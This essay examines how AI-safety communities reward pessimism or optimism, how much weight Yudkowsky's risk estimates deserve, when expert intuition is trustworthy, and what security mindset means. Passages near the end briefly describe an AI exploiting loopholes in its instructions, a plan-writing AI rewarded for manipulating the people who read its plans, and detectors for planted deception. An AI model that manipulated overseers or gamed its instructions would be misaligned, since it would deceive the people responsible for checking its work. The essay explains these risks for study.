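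Ngo blames his own reluctance to think badly of powerful people, and he says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's silence on AI companies, he saw that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid that the field would alienate OpenAI. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo's series, he also alleges that people later trusted Anthropic too much in the same way.

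His account of his own motives is fairly good evidence because it embarrasses him. His account of other people's motives is weaker evidence, and he concedes that it is hard to know what led any one person to accept an argument. Some of them may have believed in overhangs for good reasons. But his downvote shows that members of a forum with no commercial interest of its own can still penalise criticism of companies, if enough of them work for those companies or hope to influence them.

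### Wentworth's tone

Wentworth's postmortem was itself a bleak judgement on other people's plans. He asked readers to take it as given that most of the field was avoiding the hard problems, linked to longer arguments elsewhere, and apologised for being unfair to the researchers he described. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised. He was flattered, and agreed that theory was neglected, but he thought that blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly and that in parts of the rationalist community they had turned into smugness. He thought this was getting worse as AI safety became more mainstream and the community's relative influence shrank. He also defended several kinds of work that Wentworth's followers look down on, including demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, which he thought had probably influenced policy more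 than long conceptual essays.

Someone replied that mainstream ideas win by default, so a critic who expects those ideas to get everyone killed has to argue against them. This is a good reason to speak up, and perhaps to be rude, but a much weaker reason to dismiss everything at once, because a critic can oppose a plan just as firmly by saying which step fails. Wentworth had tried to do that in the posts he linked to, but anyone who read only the postmortem saw his conclusion but not his reasons.

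The post also earned 328 karma, the forum's total of votes. One later reviewer guessed that it did so well only because it was provocative, while another found much of it insightful. The post argues that the field rewards easy optimism, but if the first reviewer is right, it did well because the forum rewards harsh pessimism.

### How both accounts can be true

The two accounts mostly concern different behaviour. Violet Hour writes about what people believe and say, while Wentworth writes about what they work on. Bob may think that humanity is almost certainly doomed, say so often, and still get a grant for a modest, achievable project. A community could easily admire gloomy talk while funding hopeful work.

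Rewards also differ between forums and laboratories. On a forum, votes and replies go to posts that people find striking. One reader of Wentworth's post doubted that newcomers flinch from hard problems, since the community rewards people for pointing out new difficulties. At a laboratory with a product to release, a researcher who doubts the safety plan is criticising colleagues and an employer. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Paul Christiano made while working there, though Ngo admits that hardly anyone criticises their own company in public.

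Funders may have reasons to reward both pessimism and optimism. A funder that exists to reduce the risk from AI has some reason to think the risk is large, because otherwise it should close. It also needs to show its donors results, so it prefers applicants who expect to produce them. The press likes both to publish predictions of doom and to debunk them, as the headline of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* illustrates. A researcher could therefore gain by sounding desperate on LessWrong and confident in a grant application, without changing their beliefs.

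Filters can also oppose each other inside one field. In the invented example, the field's 38 members had an average estimate of 37%. Suppose that half of the most pessimistic group decide, like Alice, that technical research is hopeless and leave it. The average among the remaining 29 is about 30%, still well above the 20% among everyone who studied the arguments. The technical researchers are therefore selected for pessimism compared with everyone who studied the arguments, but for optimism compared with the original field.

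### Whether pessimism is still contrarian

Whether an opinion is contrarian depends on the audience. The view that AI might destroy humanity has been ordinary on LessWrong for many years. It became respectable elsewhere in May 2023, when many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for the industry to pace its progress, and Altman said he agreed. Employees of AI companies had also publicly called for slower development.

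People inside the companies can be pessimistic in private too. Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces an interview with a writer who asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left. This pessimism is about work rather than extinction, but it is hard to call someone a dissident for being pessimistic among these researchers.

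People still disagree about the size of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An estimate of 99% is still contrarian almost everywhere. So is a specific charge against a company, at least among people who might work there. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that the movement to pause or stop AI had a courage that everyone else in the field lacked, which suggests he still thought people risked something by opposing the companies. Many speakers now risk little by giving a general warning, so a listener should no longer give someone much credit for bravery just for making one.

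A chief executive's warning is hard to interpret because it may hurt the company, or it may improve the company's reputation or help it shape regulation. Listeners will learn more from what the company then gives up than from how grave the executive sounds.

### Checking one's own group

An organiser can begin by checking which statements people have to defend. They can go through seminar recordings or a few months of forum threads, collect 100 statements that some plan will fail and 100 that some plan will work, and count how many of each kind were met with a request for evidence. If people challenged 28 of the pessimistic statements and 58 of the optimistic ones (these figures are invented), the group would seem to ask for evidence less often when a statement is pessimistic.

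It may not, however, because the statements could differ in other ways:

| | Bleak statements | Hopeful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Named the step that fails or works | 70, of which 7 challenged | 20, of which 2 challenged |
| Named no step | 30, of which 21 challenged | 80, of which 56 challenged |
| Total | 100, of which 28 challenged | 100, of which 58 challenged |

In this example, people challenged 10% of the specific statements and 70% of the vague ones, whichever side they were on. The group treated both sides alike, and optimists were challenged more often because they were vaguer. If the gap had remained within each row, the organiser would have had better evidence of a bias. Two people should sort the statements separately, because someone who expects a bias can easily judge vagueness to fit that expectation. They should also record who was speaking, in case the group leaves only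 its senior pessimists unchallenged.

In hiring and funding, too, the share of jobs or grants that go to pessimists doesn't show whether pessimism is rewarded, because it also depends on how many pessimists applied. Suppose 24 of a funder's 30 grants go to pessimists. If 80 of the 100 applicants were pessimists, the funder accepted pessimists and others at the same rate, 30%. The records have to include rejected applicants and what every applicant believed before the decision, because people may adopt the views of whoever hires them. They should also cover people who leave, or they will miss cases like Alice's. She learned something valuable about a hard problem and then disappeared from her funder's files, while Bob's results stayed in them.

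Even a rough count can correct a confident guess. Wentworth thought that university clubs run by effective altruists had been the main route into alignment work. In a one-paragraph reply, a commenter familiar with MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that only about 20% of its participants over the last four or so rounds had been undergraduates, and that personal recommendations and posts on X brought in more applicants than student groups did. MATS is only one programme, and these figures don't measure anyone's opinions.

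The remaining check is whether an author's name changes how readers respond to a claim. The organiser collects several written objections to a plan, and reassurances about it, from members of the group. A random half of the readers see each text with its author's name, and the rest see it without. Everyone estimates the plan's chance of success before and after reading, and notes whether they would ask for evidence. The organiser doesn't have to deceive anyone with false names, but readers may recognise an author's style. If seeing a senior person's name makes readers accept that person's warnings without question, but has no effect on how they receive the reassurances, the group is rewarding pessimism in particular. If the name helps both equally, the group is rewarding seniority, which may be justified if its senior members are more often right.

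In a small group, chance could easily explain a small gap, such as 7 of 10 readers accepting a claim with the name and 4 of 10 accepting it without. Having each reader judge a dozen texts helps distinguish a real difference from chance.

Who asks the question may also affect the answers. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, trying to explain its respondents' high estimates, guessed that some people give lower estimates when their names will be public, and that others had given higher ones because they knew the surveyor worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. Nobody there tested these guesses, but they are a good reason to collect answers anonymously and to have someone without well-known views run the survey.

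### The evidence that exists

The surveys discussed above measure beliefs, such as how likely experts think a catastrophe is or why they disagree about it. To measure rewards, a researcher would have to connect what people said with the votes, questions, invitations, grants and jobs they received afterwards. Wentworth, Ngo and Violet Hour argue from what they have seen and felt, and the surveys can't show which of them is right.

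Forums such as LessWrong publicly display posts, comments and vote totals, so anyone could compare how readers treat bleak and hopeful posts of similar quality. Judging quality would be the hard part, because people who know a post's score will tend to see more merit in popular posts. Funders and training programmes keep their application records private, so they would have to analyse the records themselves or give an outsider access.

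### Why motives cannot settle the question

Even if the counts show a bias, it would be a mistake to judge an objection by whether its author gains or loses from making it.

Scientific American reported that AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other backers of the movement who had supported campaigns about existential risk. Some researchers suggested that this funding had influenced how the survey framed its questions. Their suspicion is a good reason to read the questions and to ask half of a new sample the same thing in different words. If the answers change, the wording was a problem no matter who paid for the survey, and if they stay the same, it was harmless. The funding doesn't show whether AI will cause a catastrophe in either case.

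Christiano's forecast about the speed of AI progress is an example from the other side. In 2018 he argued that AI would improve gradually, without the sudden leap to superintelligence that Yudkowsky had predicted. Christiano worked at OpenAI, and his conclusion suited a company building ever larger models, so a suspicious reader could have dismissed it. Yet Ngo, who harshly criticizes Christiano's silence on OpenAI, says events have vindicated Christiano in expecting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally did.

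It is also too easy to find a motive for either side, since optimists have salaries to protect and pessimists have reputations. Wentworth says that someone who flinches from a hard problem will always find another rationalisation. On that view, any argument for Bob's project can be taken as more evidence that he is flinching, even if his project is the one that would work.

Motives matter when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Someone who gains by giving warnings will probably warn against more sound plans, as the gloomy mechanic did with sound cars, and that brings the likelihood ratio of each warning closer to one. If the ratio were exactly one, the listener would have no reason to raise or lower their earlier estimate of the plan's risk.

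## How to weigh a senior researcher's intuition

Besides a speaker's motives, a listener can consider how often the speaker has been right. AI safety researchers argued about this at length in response to Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take the risk from AI very seriously, but should not defer to his estimate of that risk more than to that of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and often warns against too much of it.

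### How readers received "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel decided to write after Yudkowsky's April "Death with Dignity" announcement, which alarmed many readers although it gave no substantial new arguments that the risk was high. (*AGI ruin* gave such arguments two months later.) Garfinkel could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much impact, so he concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs were influencing people separately from his arguments.

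Comments on the announcement partly support this. One reader said that the post, along with an unworkable strategy in another group's report, had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and this finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Another decided that they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. A third was dismayed that the post got so many votes and didn't see how it would help anyone. Someone else said that their brother, whom they greatly respected, ignored AI risk because he saw Yudkowsky as alarmist and somewhat cultish. He was also judging the argument by the speaker, but this led him to dismiss it rather than accept it.

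Nobody knows how these readers would have reacted to the same text from a stranger. The announcement did contain arguments, but they were about how to behave. It warned people against adopting hopeful assumptions just because the gloomy ones seem to leave them nothing to do, and one reader praised it for that. Readers also learned something from the fact that Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had given up, just as a car buyer learns something when a mechanic refuses to drive the car. Whether they gave the announcement too much credit therefore depends on how reliable his judgement is.

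### Garfinkel's six examples

A track record is a person's past predictions, including the failed ones, set against what happened. Garfinkel gave six examples that he thought counted against Yudkowsky's:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought that it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also developing a programming language for the purpose, and its documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve.
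- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement who would combine a few deep insights with published research and write a program able to improve itself. An explosion of intelligence would follow. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data, which have since been central to progress.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, as he later recalled, and wrote as though the arguments were tight. Garfinkel thought they had important gaps.
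- In 2016 he began an introduction to AI risk with a coherence argument, which starts from theorems about rational choice and draws conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Several critics have since argued that the theorems imply little or nothing about this.
- As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Only the first two predictions had clearly failed. Garfinkel thought the third would probably fail too, but it concerned systems nobody had built. The fourth and fifth count against Yudkowsky only if Garfinkel's criticisms of the arguments are correct.

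Yudkowsky's mistakes include optimistic predictions as well as gloomy ones. In 2001, for example, he was far too hopeful about his own team. Garfinkel saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and a listener who agrees should treat Yudkowsky's extreme probabilities as less extreme, whether they are hopeful or gloomy. The examples give no reason to discount his warnings more than his other predictions.

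Garfinkel said from the start that he had cherry-picked the examples and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a full review. To work out a likelihood ratio, a listener would need to know how often Yudkowsky gives warnings when the danger is real and how often he gives them when it isn't. A few false alarms, chosen because they were false, show only that he sometimes warns of dangers that aren't real.

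### What Garfinkel would have done differently

After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel listed the post's mistakes. The most serious was that he had presented evidence of Yudkowsky's mixed record but had hardly tried to weigh it against the fact that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject longer than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. He said he should either have defended his main claim properly or called the post "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates".

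He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. The examples were the ones that came to mind. He couldn't show they were typical and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count, so he called them cherry-picked. He would also have said more precisely that great confidence in sudden AI progress was unreasonable in the 2000s, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. And he might have dropped the coherence example, since commenters had suggested a more favourable reading of it.

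Garfinkel did not retract the rest. One critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. He replied that very few people of that age decide a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years working there. He also denied that pioneers are always the best judges of their own ideas. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it did. A pioneer has had longer to think, but may be attached to the idea, or may have been early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it.

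### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that there was a good case for calling him overconfident. He downvoted the post anyway. He thought it was plainly false that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than any other smart person who had studied AI risk.

Ngo's main argument was that deference helps people choose which of the many possible ideas about a new technology to take seriously. Someone who has repeatedly found important ideas is a good guide to this, even if his probabilities are too extreme. Ngo would therefore defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, without adopting his probabilities.

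Ngo also thought that Garfinkel's method rewards people for saying little. Suppose one researcher makes ten bold claims, three of them right and important, and another makes none. A critic could list seven mistakes by the first and none by the second, even though the field learned far more from the first. Ngo argued that most people in AI safety have never made big claims, often because they didn't have the early insights themselves, and so have no mixed record. This is easy to miss in hindsight because people underestimate how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

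A related problem is that some people report the view they reached on their own, while others first adjust it toward what everybody else thinks. The second group usually looks more sensible. But if a community rewards them for it, people end up deferring to others who are themselves deferring, and those who think for themselves in public lose influence.

Finally, Ngo pointed out that deference is closely tied to status, so a post like Garfinkel's can easily come across as an instruction to respect someone less. He thought that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence about him than anything in the post. Garfinkel was not convinced, and the argument has a gap. People's agreement is evidence that Yudkowsky was right if they moved because they had checked his arguments, but if they moved because they trusted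 him, it mostly repeats his own opinion.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that whether his probabilities deserved unusual weight was a separate question. By 2022, the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5% or 99%.

### Whether the probabilities matter

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that Ngo's view suits researchers looking for ideas but not people with decisions to make. One of his examples was a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. The funder's choice could depend entirely on whose estimate of the risk from AI they use. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%.

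Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand. Another participant thought it left out "miracles", meaning any possibility that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, and guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was about 95%. But even at 95%, the biosecurity work would be worth only a tenth as much as at 50%.

Ngo answered with a calculation about an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who pays him no special attention uses 10%. A second funder assumes that he is twice as confident as he should be, which reduces his estimate to 45%, and gives this corrected estimate 30% of the weight:

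0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The second funder thinks the organisation is about twice as valuable as the first does. Ngo considered this a small difference in a field as uncertain as alignment. Shah thought this was a crazy way to compare uses of money, because by the same reasoning hardly any charity could look much better than another.

Ngo thought people should not defer to others one question at a time. Yudkowsky may think AI matters far more than biosecurity, but he also seems to think that money can do little about AI, and it makes no sense to adopt the first opinion without the second. Ngo preferred to give each coherent worldview some influence and use it to decide the questions that are most important according to that worldview. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that someone still has to decide how much influence each worldview gets. Cutting a worldview's share from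 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of the funder's resources.

For a seminar deciding which objections to discuss, Ngo is probably right. An objection from somebody who has often been first to notice a problem deserves an hour of the group's time, even if that person exaggerates. But a grant panel has to judge how likely the plan is to fail, and deciding that an objection is worth discussing doesn't settle that. Someone can be a good guide to the problem and still misjudge a particular plan. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014, but that someone deferring to him now might conclude "we're probably doomed", not that the chance is 99%. The same commenter thought people should listen to Yudkowsky's criticisms of other views without deferring to them, because he didn't seem to understand those views well.

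### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky defended his judgement by saying that he was drawing on a deep understanding of intelligence, rather than by citing past forecasts. He said this understanding was very hard to convey, that other people might have to do homework exercises to acquire it, and that he hadn't worked out what the exercises should be.

Adam Shimi's *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* tries to explain what this understanding could consist of. Shimi compares someone with shallow knowledge to a diner who has enjoyed the same dish twenty times. The diner expects to enjoy it again but, unlike someone who knows why the dish is good, can't say whether a new cook would spoil it. Yudkowsky's own example is Moore's law, the long, steady growth in computing power. The trend depends on human engineers, so he would not expect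 it to continue unchanged once AI systems did the engineering.

On Shimi's reading, deep knowledge is a compact account of causes that shows which kinds of hypothesis tend to be right. It rarely gives precise forecasts but can rule things out. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the part that will fail, because any such machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics. If Yudkowsky knows something similar about minds, he could be right to reject an alignment plan before he can say which step fails.

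Physicists trust thermodynamics because it has made many correct predictions, and anybody can learn it from a textbook. Yudkowsky accepts that his case is weaker. He told Ngo that if alignment were a matter of thermodynamics, they wouldn't be having the debate. Hanson wanted him to connect his abstractions to the historical record. Ngo worried that people easily overestimate how well the data support an elegant theory, and he thought testing predictions was almost the only reliable protection.

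Shimi also discusses Einstein, who in Yudkowsky's account found general relativity mostly by thinking about what a law of physics should look like. A commenter pointed out that Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong approach, and gave it up partly because his calculations didn't fit the observed orbit of Mercury. Shimi replied that Einstein must still have eliminated an enormous number of theories by reasoning, or a few observations could not have led him to the right one. Both points seem correct, and they suggest that a brilliant person's intuition can narrow a search but still needs to be checked against observations.

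Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky's side of the debates amounted to "Trust me". If Einstein had announced the conclusions of special relativity and refused to show his working, listeners should have moved toward his view only as far as his general ability and past successes justified. Shimi thought a critic could check deep knowledge by identifying the successful theories it is supposed to summarise, seeing whether those theories follow from it, and then seeing whether it rules out much when applied to a new problem. He admitted this is a lot of work. Until somebody has done it, a listener has to treat the intuition as testimony.

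### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied when this kind of testimony is reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts who make good ones. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but ended up agreeing on nearly everything.

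Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of the signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the findings to create a training programme. An expert who can't explain a judgement may therefore still be right, and careful questioning may uncover the reason.

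Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions, while long-term political forecasters meet neither. In a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

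A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. People often feel confident because their evidence fits together, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. Kahneman and Klein warn that people with such evidence tend to speak too assertively and that others then believe them too readily. A senior researcher who sounds certain that a plan will fail may be sincere, but that certainty adds little evidence that it will.

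They also found that most experts are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at noticing fraud. Both the expert and the audience can find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

### Which alignment questions meet the conditions

Kahneman and Klein did not write about AI safety, but their conditions suggest roughly these answers:

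| Question | Can experience reveal reliable patterns? | How soon does the judge learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this detector catch deception that researchers have planted in a current model? | Probably, because researchers can run many similar tests | Days or weeks |
| Will this research project produce a usable result? | To some extent | Months or years |
| Will a company delay a release after an internal warning? | Weakly, because there are few cases and companies differ | Months, and outsiders may never hear |
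| When will AI match people at nearly all work? | Hardly, because it happens at most once | Years or decades |
| Will this plan control a system far more capable than people? | Not until such systems exist | Perhaps too late to learn from it |

A researcher who has tested fifty detectors may have excellent intuitions about the next one. If she says it will fail but can't explain why, the designer should still take her seriously. Her opinion about a vastly more capable system deserves less weight because she has had no practice with one, though the audience may not notice the difference if she uses the same tone. The same limit applies to optimists who have watched many problems in current models get easier, since they haven't had practice with superhuman systems either.

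Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and seemed to be right. Something similar could happen in research if a respected critic dismisses a plan and everybody abandons it. The plan never produces anything, and the critic may remember this as another correct prediction, although nobody tested the plan.

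These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. Engineers calculated the path of the first Moon rocket before any rocket had flown there, but they could show their calculations. A researcher may likewise have a sound argument about superhuman systems without any practice or feedback. Listeners should then judge the argument, because they have little reason to trust the researcher's feeling of certainty on this question.

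### Whom people defer to

In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to on AI timelines, forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. The 91 respondents could each rank up to three choices. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on timelines for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone below them, or more. The overall picture was the same when first choices counted for three points, second choices for two and third choices for one.

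Yudkowsky would probably have ranked higher if these users had simply deferred to the most pessimistic prominent figure. But the survey was about when advanced AI would arrive, not whether it would be safe, and people may defer to different authorities on the two questions. The respondents also volunteered, so they probably don't represent the forums as a whole.

Clarke had not expected so many people to say they relied on their own view, and he suspected some said so because it is cool to have one. A commenter thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, since people may not like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. It is also unclear how much someone must check another person's opinion before it counts as their own, and respondents may have drawn that line in different places.

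Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who heard similar dates from all three people might think that three experts had reached the same answer independently. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular authorities deferred to the more popular ones, which would further reduce the number of independent opinions.

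### Counting one opinion ten times

Mistaking copies for separate opinions can greatly change a listener's estimate. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan has a fatal flaw (all the figures here are invented). Ten colleagues then tell him that it does, but all ten are repeating one senior researcher's warning without having checked it. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, so he should multiply his odds of 1 to 4 by 3, which gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of a fatal flaw. The ten reports together justify only this one update, because the colleagues would have repeated her warning whether she was right or wrong.

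If the listener treats the reports as independent, he multiplies by 3 ten times. His odds become about 14,800 to 1, and he is more than 99.9% sure that the plan is broken. The size of the mistake depends on how many separate sources there really are:

| Separate sources, each with a ratio of 3 | Chance of a fatal flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 99.99% |

A community can become almost certain just because its members report each other's opinions as their own, even when nobody lies or exaggerates, as in this example.

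Colleagues seldom just repeat a senior researcher's view. Suppose one of the ten looked at the plan herself, and would agree with the senior researcher 80% of the time if there was a flaw and 60% of the time if there wasn't. Her agreement is then about 1.3 times as likely if there is a flaw (0.8 divided by 0.6), so it raises the chance of a flaw from 43% to 50%. That is much weaker evidence than if she had found the flaw independently, because she might well have agreed even if there was no flaw.

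### Steps for a listener

Suppose a senior researcher at a seminar gives a plan a 5% chance of working. A listener who can't evaluate the plan on their own could weigh that estimate in four steps.

1. Separate the researcher's own view from what she has absorbed. Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) asks people to do this whenever they give a date for advanced AI, and suggests doing the same for estimates of the chance of doom. Clarke offers some model sentences, including "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". The listener can ask the researcher what she thought before she heard anyone else's opinion. If she started at 30% and came down to 5% because respected friends were gloomier, the listener should count 30% as her opinion and find out what the friends know.

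2. Find the domain of her record. The listener needs to know which of her past judgements resemble this one, how soon she found out whether they were right, and who chose the examples. Successful predictions about experiments on current models are good evidence about another such experiment. They are much weaker evidence about a system that doesn't exist yet. A formal score would help, if she has made enough forecasts that somebody can check.

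3. Count the independent sources. The listener should ask each person who agrees with her where they got the opinion, and keep asking until the answers stop leading to somebody else. Two people may even turn out to be deferring to each other. Anyone who reached the conclusion before hearing hers, or by a different argument, counts as a separate source.

4. Ask for the reason as well as the number. One of the discussions under Shimi's post shows how much this can help. A reader didn't see the danger in an AI that only writes plans, since people could read a plan and refuse to carry it out. Another had once thought the same and explained what had changed their mind. Somebody has to train the AI by rewarding some plans over others. If they reward any plan that would succeed, it will write effective plans that nobody would want to use. If they reward only plans that people approve of, it has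 an incentive to write plans that manipulate the people reading them. The first reader found this much more persuasive than the general warning, and immediately suggested ways to fix the problem.

A listener can hear a reason and still defer to the person who gave it. One commenter on Clarke's post warned that people often think a technical argument has convinced them when they have only used it as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted he had done this many times. A listener can test himself by asking whether the same reason would convince him if it came from a first-year student, and whether he could defend it if somebody challenged it.

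## How to answer the charge of lacking security mindset

When a listener asks which step of a plan will fail, the objector sometimes replies that anyone with security mindset would already know. Security mindset is a real skill, and the listener may well lack it, but that doesn't affect whether the plan is sound.

### From ant farms to passwords

The security expert Bruce Schneier did much to spread the phrase "security mindset", though LessWrong's wiki page *Security Mindset* leaves open whether he coined it. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card to send to the manufacturer, who would post ants to the address written on it. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

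Bruce Schneier contrasted engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. He guessed that this way of thinking is far harder to teach than cryptography, but he praised a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. One student in the course noticed that a car dealership returned her car after she gave only her last name, and she wrote about how a thief could exploit this.

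Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals consider people who game a system on purpose. This reader added that listening to the engineer is often better, because accidents can be far more common than attacks.

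In November 2017 Yudkowsky wrote two fictional dialogues about security mindset. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral tells a philanthropist called Amber that the skill has two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is finding the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

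Coral's main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that a thief will read the password file, so he encrypts it. But the computer needs a key to decrypt the file, and the thief may steal the key too. Hiding more keys in more places helps little, because someone who can read the file and the first key can probably read the rest. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. At each login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type in, unless it was weak enough to guess. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

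### Why a harmless flaw can become fatal

Coral uses arithmetic to explain why security differs from ordinary debugging. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. That is only one input in 10^2300, so trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. Coral thinks that the attacker's search matters more than the attacker's malice. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can reach states that ordinary use never would.

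A capable AI system also searches through many possible actions for those that best achieve its goal. If a loophole in its instructions achieves the goal with less effort than honest work, a good enough search will tend to find it. Nate Soares compares this to an intelligent attacker who breaks into a program by combining a dozen vulnerabilities, none of them serious in normal use. A designer who tested each vulnerability separately would judge them all harmless.

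Real attackers have exploited flaws that looked harmless. Yudkowsky's dialogue quotes *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, in which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy responds to Schneier's essay. Companies used to send customers emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that any reply would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this without foreseeing it, by using only domains it owned.

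Yudkowsky applies the same principle to AI. He was discussing how to measure a system's improvement overnight, when no programmer was watching, and the other person doubted that an AGI could improve so fast. Yudkowsky answered that the designer should not have to guess. The system should stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that the design doesn't depend on how fast the system improves. Security mindset is most useful in this form, because it identifies the assumption (slow improvement), what happens if the assumption is false, and a repair. The designer can judge all three without asking whether she has security mindset.

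Removing assumptions takes time and money, however. A commenter who had worked in fraud prevention pointed out that businesses put up with some fraud because it is a tiny share of their costs. Treating every security hole as dangerous may be right for someone writing one program but wrong for someone dividing a whole company's budget. A researcher replying to MIRI's version of the argument similarly argued that an alignment plan that works even under the worst assumptions would take much longer, and that nobody knows whether there is time. The researcher hoped that AI systems would first fail in ways people survive, which would show designers ways of failing they hadn't imagined. Anyone who accepts the claim in *AGI ruin* that alignment has to work on the first dangerous try can't count on this. Two people can therefore share the habit of looking for flaws and still disagree about which ones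 to fix first.

### When the phrase describes the opponent

Someone who mentions security mindset may be pointing to a flaw, as Yudkowsky did with the overnight improvement, or describing their opponent. If they also treat disagreement as evidence that the opponent lacks security mindset, no answer the opponent gives will count.

A reader of Schneier's essay argued that police officers, accountants and engineers all think about failure, so security people weren't special. Less than four hours after the essay appeared, somebody replied that the reader "obviously" lacked "the skill to read between the lines", and that this proved Schneier's point. After that, anyone who wanted to discuss the claim about other professions first had to defend the reader's ability to think.

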